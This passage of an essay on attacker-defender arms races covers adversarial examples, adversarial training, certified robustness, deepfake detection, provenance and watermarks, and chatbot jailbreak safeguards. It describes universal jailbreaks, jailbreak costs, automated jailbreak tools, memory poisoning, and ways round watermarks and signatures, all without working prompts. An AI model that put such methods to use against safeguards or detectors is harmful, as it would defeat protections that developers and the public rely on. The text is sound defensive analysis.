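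*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break one proposed defence after another. The cycle also extends well beyond images. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a three-layer defence for language models that cut a fixed attack's success rate from 79% to 1%, but against an adaptive attack it did no better than no defence at all.

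### What publication rewards

The way researchers earn credit may partly explain why published defences kept failing. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that an attack paper keeps its prestige even after the attack is out of date, because readers think it revealed something basic about how models fail. A defence looks like a temporary repair, and it has to work across many models and attackers, while an attack has to work only once.

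Zhang classified 1,162 works cited in 16 review papers and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In other surveys the ratio averaged 2.15 to 1. These counts fit the argument but do not establish it, since there may be more attack papers because attacks are easier to produce. Zhang also found slightly more defence papers than attack papers at ICLR and the two other conferences from which Tramèr and colleagues took their thirteen defences, so researchers can evidently get defences published there.

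Published defences may have kept failing because researchers are rewarded at publication, whether or not their defences later hold up. A prey animal whose defence fails gets eaten, but a researcher whose defence fails has usually published it already, and the person who breaks it gets a paper too. The life-dinner principle hardly applies, because neither side loses much. Reviewers select defences that look strong when they read about them, and review doesn't require a defence to survive in use. Attackers and defenders also aren't separate populations. Aleksander Mądry helped develop the best-known form of adversarial training and also helped break the thirteen defences in 2020.

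### Training on the attacks

The defence with the best record is adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the correct answers. It is a minimax problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ]

The inner part finds the change δ that does the most damage to the current model. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce that damage, averaged over the training images. In effect, the defender runs many rounds of attack and defence before publishing, so the real attacker is no longer the first to seriously attack the model.

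Adversarial training is only as good as the attack it uses. When the designers of thermometer encoding combined it with adversarial training, they reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30%, which was worse than adversarial training alone, because the model had trained against a weak attack. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, takes a lot of computation for large models and makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images.

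Still, it has produced lasting progress. RobustBench, a standard benchmark, tests models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with the usual bound of 8 out of 255. The highest score in CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, an incomplete list of results, is 71.1%, for a model from 2023, so the best score today is at least that high. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% in 2018, but they used different attacks, so the gain is approximate. RobustBench also uses a standard set of attacks, and an attack designed by hand for a particular model might lower its score further. The 2023 model still gets nearly three in ten images wrong under attack, whereas ordinary classifiers were already right on about 95% of unaltered images in 2018.

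### Proof instead of testing

Certified robustness is an attempt to end the race altogether. The defender proves that no change up to some size *r* can alter the model's answer:

*f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ *r*

This covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so the attacker gains nothing by moving second, provided that the change stays within *r*.

The most widely applicable method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. The certified distance is

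*r* = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p₁*) − Φ⁻¹(*p₂*)]

where σ is the amount of noise, *p₁* is a cautious low estimate of how often the winning label comes up, *p₂* is a cautious high estimate for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.5 and the two estimates are 90% and 10%, *r* is about 0.64. On the same scale, turning one pixel of a grey image from black to white is a change of 1. Because the method relies on sampling, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

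Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that certificates do not yet give security. A certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. A classifier that gave every image the same label would earn a certificate for all of them. An adversarial example can also earn one, so users cannot rely on a certificate to check whether someone has tampered with the image. A certificate may also help an attacker by narrowing the search for adversarial examples.

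The objection to relying on a certificate is strongest when nobody knows how much the attacker is willing to change. A certificate guarantees that the model gives the same answer on the original image and on any altered image within a set distance of it, but a real attacker doesn't have to stay within that distance or use that way of measuring it. A rotated image, for example, may look the same to a person and still lie far outside the bound. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) also describes a "Shadow Attack" that has beaten certified defences in practice. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines provable guarantees, practical robustness and the ability to scale.

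### Letting both sides adapt

In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) keep the arms-race model but propose testing it properly, by letting both attacker and defender adapt. Their attacker sees only the model's answers, like Lowd and Meek's spammer with a test account, and has to send thousands of slightly different images. The defender watches for suspiciously similar images and answers them with the second most likely label, which misleads the attacker. Each side tunes its settings against the other using reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards.

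The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, for two existing attack methods.

| Who adapts | Guessing Smart | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0 | 7 |
| Attacker, against the untuned defence | 93 | 85 |
| Defender, against the untuned attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker, against that tuned defence | 30 | 2 |
| Defender, against that tuned attack | 0 | 0 |
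| Both at once, best result for the attacker | 5 | 23 |
| Both at once, best result for the defender | 0 | 1 |

Whichever side adapts last does better, and when that is the defender, the attack fails completely. A test can therefore make the same defence look weak or excellent, depending on which side adapted last before the test ended. The defence also barely reduced accuracy on legitimate images.

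Success rates swung back and forth and then levelled off, which Tsingenopoulos and colleagues take as a sign of equilibrium. With so few rounds, the swings may reflect little more than which side had adapted last. How a tuned defence performs against an unfamiliar attack is a better clue to cycling. When they tested their defence against a rival group's adaptive version of HopSkipJump, the attack succeeded 50% of the time, and retraining the defence reduced this to 5%. The defence had evidently specialised somewhat in stopping the earlier attack, but they did not report whether the retrained version could still stop it.

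Their method is also narrower than adversarial training. It does nothing against an attacker who has a copy of the model and can work in private, and the learning only adjusts settings that a person has supplied. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues leave the automatic invention of new kinds of attack to future work, and Tramèr and colleagues had argued that fitting an attack to a defence cannot be automated.

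## Deepfake detectors and language-model safeguards in use

Deepfake detectors and chatbot safeguards, unlike most published defences against adversarial examples, have to deal with fraudsters and people who want help building weapons. A deepfake is synthetic or altered video, audio or imagery that passes for a recording of a real person or event. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce output its developer tried to block with training or filters.

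### How a deepfake detector loses its cue

A detector relies on a cue, meaning something that generators get wrong, and in 2018 one such cue was blinking. *In Ictu Oculi* (Li, Chang and Lyu, 2018) pointed out that people in early deepfakes rarely blinked, because the generators had learned faces from photographs, few of which show closed eyes. Li and colleagues estimated that a camera would catch a person mid-blink in about 7.5% of shots, and people seldom publish those.

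The researchers trained a network to tell open eyes from closed ones by comparing successive frames. It did this almost perfectly, but that result does not measure how well it detects fake videos. They warned that skilled forgers could add realistic blinking with better models and more training data.

Some detectors also looked for a pulse, assuming that deepfakes lost it. Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin, and software can use this to measure heart rate from a video to within two or three beats per minute, according to BBC Science Focus' *Deepfakes have heartbeats*. In 2025, researchers at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin found that when a forger puts a new face on a video of a real person, a good deepfake keeps that person's heartbeat (Fraunhofer HHI, 2025). The researchers proposed checking how blood flows through different parts of the face instead.

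The security writer Schneier (2025) predicted in *Another Move in the Deepfake Creation/Detection Arms Race* that AI models would learn to imitate this too. He may be right, but deepfakes had a pulse only because generators had become good enough at copying skin to preserve the one in the original video. Nobody had added it to fool a detector, just as the rabbits had not grown thicker winter coats in response to their opponent.

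### Generators that train against a detector

One type of generator does adapt to a detector. A generative adversarial network consists of two networks that train together. The generator makes images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. The two pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

min over *G*, max over *D* of E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

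Here *x* is a real image, *z* is random noise, *G*(*z*) is the fake that the generator makes from the noise, and *D* is the discriminator's estimate of the chance that an image is real. If the estimate for a fake is 10%, the second term is about −0.1. If the generator improves the fake until the estimate reaches 90%, the term falls to about −2.3. The discriminator then adjusts to raise the total again.

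This is reciprocal adaptation in the biological sense, but it happens on one developer's computer and stops when training ends. The discriminator is also a different program from the detectors that the public uses. Li and colleagues tested deepfakes from software that used this method, and those fakes still didn't blink. Presumably the discriminator had also been trained on few images of closed eyes, and so hadn't learned to reject a face that never closed them.

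Many newer generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into a picture in small steps and don't need a discriminator. Their developers aim for realistic video mainly because customers want it. Detector makers respond to each new generator, but most of the improvement in generators would probably have happened without detectors.

### Old detectors and new fakes

Researchers usually score detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

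*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. It reported that freely available detectors had an AUC 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older test sets, although its individual video scores imply a fall closer to 41%. One audio detector's AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

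Commercial detectors did better, and the best ones correctly classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio and 82% of images. Chandra and colleagues estimated that trained human analysts would get at least 90% right. Their collection is probably harder to classify than typical deepfakes online, because people often submitted items they could not judge themselves.

Poor tuning also explains part of the gap. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) chose better settings for one of the free image detectors that Chandra and colleagues had retrained. Its accuracy rose from 63% to 81%, almost level with the best commercial product.

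A newer test, *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), uses videos in which the whole scene is synthetic. It combines 2,420 clips of people speaking in public, made with seven recent generators, and 271 real ones. The best of nine detectors had an AUC of 0.70. Another scored 0.94 on a recent collection of face swaps and similar fakes, but 0.50 on *DF26*.

Volunteers recognised 53% of the fakes and 76% of the real videos. They labelled clips from one generator as fake only 25% of the time, about as often as they mislabelled real videos. Three of the detectors scored between 0.80 and 0.84 on that generator, so they must have picked up traces that people can't see.

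All nine detectors were trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces, so the test mostly shows how poorly old training data prepares detectors for newer fakes. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one recent generator, and its AUC on Google's Veo 3.1 rose from 0.77 to 0.96. But retraining on a second generator barely changed its average score, and retraining on a third lowered it.

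Deepfake detectors can go out of date within months. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, built one with an AUC above 0.998 on current fakes. The share of fakes it caught fell by more than 30% on fakes made with techniques six months newer. *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) tested 618 combinations of training methods and settings on generators in order of release, and even the best detector soon did no better than chance.

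These results don't show whether new detectors still catch old fakes, which is the other half of a time-shift test. In *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025), a detector trained on 2025 fakes did badly on several older collections, which looks like cycling. But cycling would not explain why a detector trained on the 2019 collection matched or beat the 2025-trained detector on a wider range of tests, including many recent ones. The 2019 collection contains more varied fakes, and variety probably mattered more than age. Developers can avoid much of the forgetting by training on both old and new fakes.

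BitMind, a company that sells deepfake detection, has set up a contest in which both sides respond to each other. It pays outsiders to make fakes that fool the current detectors, and pays others to build detectors that catch them. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, report that the score of the company's video detector rose from 0.864 to 0.936 over successive versions, on fakes from generators that the earliest version had not been trained on.

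Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind and were testing its detector, but they also reported an unfavourable result. When limited to wrongly flagging 1% of genuine videos, the detector caught only 24% of the fakes among the videos from *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. Most videos online are genuine, so a platform that accepted a higher rate of false alarms would wrongly flag huge numbers of videos.

### Proving that a recording is genuine

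Provenance records do not depend on spotting mistakes in a fake. A camera or editing program attaches a cryptographic signature to a file, and anyone can later check who signed it and whether the file has changed since. Fraunhofer HHI suggests that such markers could become essential standards. A watermark instead identifies generated content. The generator hides a pattern in everything it makes, and the developer's software can later find it.

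A valid signature is good evidence of where a file came from, but a missing one is only weak evidence that the file is fake, because most genuine recordings are unsigned and websites often strip signatures when they compress uploads. Someone could also get a valid signature for a deepfake by playing it on a screen and filming it with a signing camera.

Watermarks depend on whoever runs the generator to add them. A forger can run an open model without a watermark, or try to remove one by editing the video. The clips that Shykula and colleagues bought through a commercial service had no visible watermarks, but they may have had hidden ones.

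### Repairing a chatbot's safeguards

With jailbreaks, it is much clearer that each side is responding to the other. When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer reproduces it and then retrains the model or adds a filter. Attackers then look for a variant that still works.

The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on most forbidden requests in a subject. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, some of them within hours. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* relays OpenAI's own account that it then blocked the specific attacks the Institute had reported.

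Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to block whole families of attacks at once. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced two filters, one for the user's request and one for the model's reply. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden material. In its automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the computing required by 23%. In a public challenge in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

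*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic responded to further attacks. Testers had found two kinds that beat the original filters, but such attacks could also make the model less accurate. Its score on a hard science test fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another, so an attacker who gets past a filter may receive a worse answer.

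Anthropic replaced the pair of filters with a single filter that assesses each reply together with the request. This worked better but required more computation, so the next version used a small filter to screen everything and a larger one to check only suspicious conversations. The final version also uses probes, which are classifiers that take the model's internal calculations as input as it generates a reply and need very little computation. The table compares the four systems and gives the computation each requires relative to the single filter.

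| System | Serious failures per 100,000 test queries | Universal jailbreaks found by paid testers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of filters | 1.9 | 4 | 67 |
| Single filter | 0.9 | 1 | 100 |
| Small filter, then large | 0.9 | 0 | 19 |
| Final version with probes | Lowest of the four | 0 | Under 2.5 |

The drop in failures after the first row is uncertain. Testers found two serious failures in the single filter in 226,000 queries. At the original system's rate they would have found about four, so the difference could be due to chance. Expert testers outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

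The gains in cost and convenience are much clearer. The final version flags 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system. If the 2025 system's 23% overhead is a fair guide, the final version adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it had little to gain from missing an attack that outsiders might find later.

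### Is a more expensive jailbreak a win for the defender?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures safeguards by how long experts take to break them. It found a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the Institute, put the times at about 10 minutes and 7 hours. The Institute has nevertheless found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

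Protection also varies by type of misuse. Davies said jailbreaks took about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. A model's capability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. He credited the improvement to companies' work on safeguards, so the defence seems to be a response to attackers and not a by-product of more capable models.

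Longer times do help the defender. They put off casual attackers, and they give a developer more chances to notice repeated attempts and close the account. But once someone has found a universal jailbreak, other people can reuse it:

cost per use = cost of finding the jailbreak ÷ number of uses before the developer blocks it

If a jailbreak takes 7 hours to find and 420 people use it, the effort averages one minute per person. Making jailbreaks harder to find therefore protects much better when the developer also fixes them quickly, before many people can use them. Even then, a single successful jailbreak could be disastrous if it helped someone make a biological weapon.

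Developers can also have a lot to lose. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks. An attacker whose attempt fails usually loses only some time, so under the life-dinner principle the developer would face the greater pressure.

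Money is another way to measure the cost. The research organisation FAR.AI tried about 1,500 combinations of mostly public jailbreaks on four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of them, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro yielded hundreds, at under $300 each, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

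FAR.AI's test excluded attackers who adjust to each refusal, so passing it meets only a minimum standard. The Institute's testers found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 before launch, which shows how much an attacker gains by attacking after the defence is in place. Nasr and colleagues (2025) likewise defeated twelve published defences with adaptive attacks.

Expert hours may also become a poor measure of how difficult an attack is as attackers automate the work. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

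### Defences that learn from attacks

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, September 2026) proposes safeguards that learn from attacks without retraining the model. After each task, a second AI model judges whether the first one did something harmful. If so, the system writes a general rule describing the warning signs and the right response, and stores it in a library. Before the next task, the system adds the most relevant rules to the first model's instructions.

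Le and colleagues tested this against automated attackers that revise their prompts after each reply. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded for one of the two attackers.

| Model | No defence | Best rival defence | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50.0 | 35.2 | 7.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15.6 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.1 | 13.9 | 10.5 |

The improvement is large for the weakest model and modest for the other two. The library should also reduce cycling, because it keeps rules against old attacks, whereas SpamAssassin's developers discarded theirs. However, the system adds only a few rules to each task and might leave out a rule that the task needs.

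It also learns only from attacks that succeed, unless its operator supplies examples beforehand, and only if the judge detects the harm. In the experiments, the judge was another copy of the model it was judging. The attackers had a limited number of attempts and might do better with more. Other researchers have shown that attackers can plant misleading memories in systems that learn this way.

### Software flaws are easier to fix for good

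AI that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, since each can search the same code. According to the Institute's report, models completed about half of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks by 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In *How big a cybersecurity threat are the latest AI models, really?*, Hulick (2026) describes the newest models as speeding up a game of cat and mouse.

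Jailbreaks resemble software flaws, but they are harder to fix. A software flaw is usually a specific mistake in the code, and once a programmer corrects it, the same attack normally stops working. Nobody can trace a jailbreak to a specific line in a language model, so a developer can block one wording of an attack and miss another.

Speed therefore matters more for software. Developers who get a new model first can search their own code for flaws before attackers have a model as good. Their head start is roughly the gap between the best closed models and freely available ones, which the Institute put at four to eight months. A patch protects only the computers that install it, and publishing one can help attackers find the flaw on the rest.
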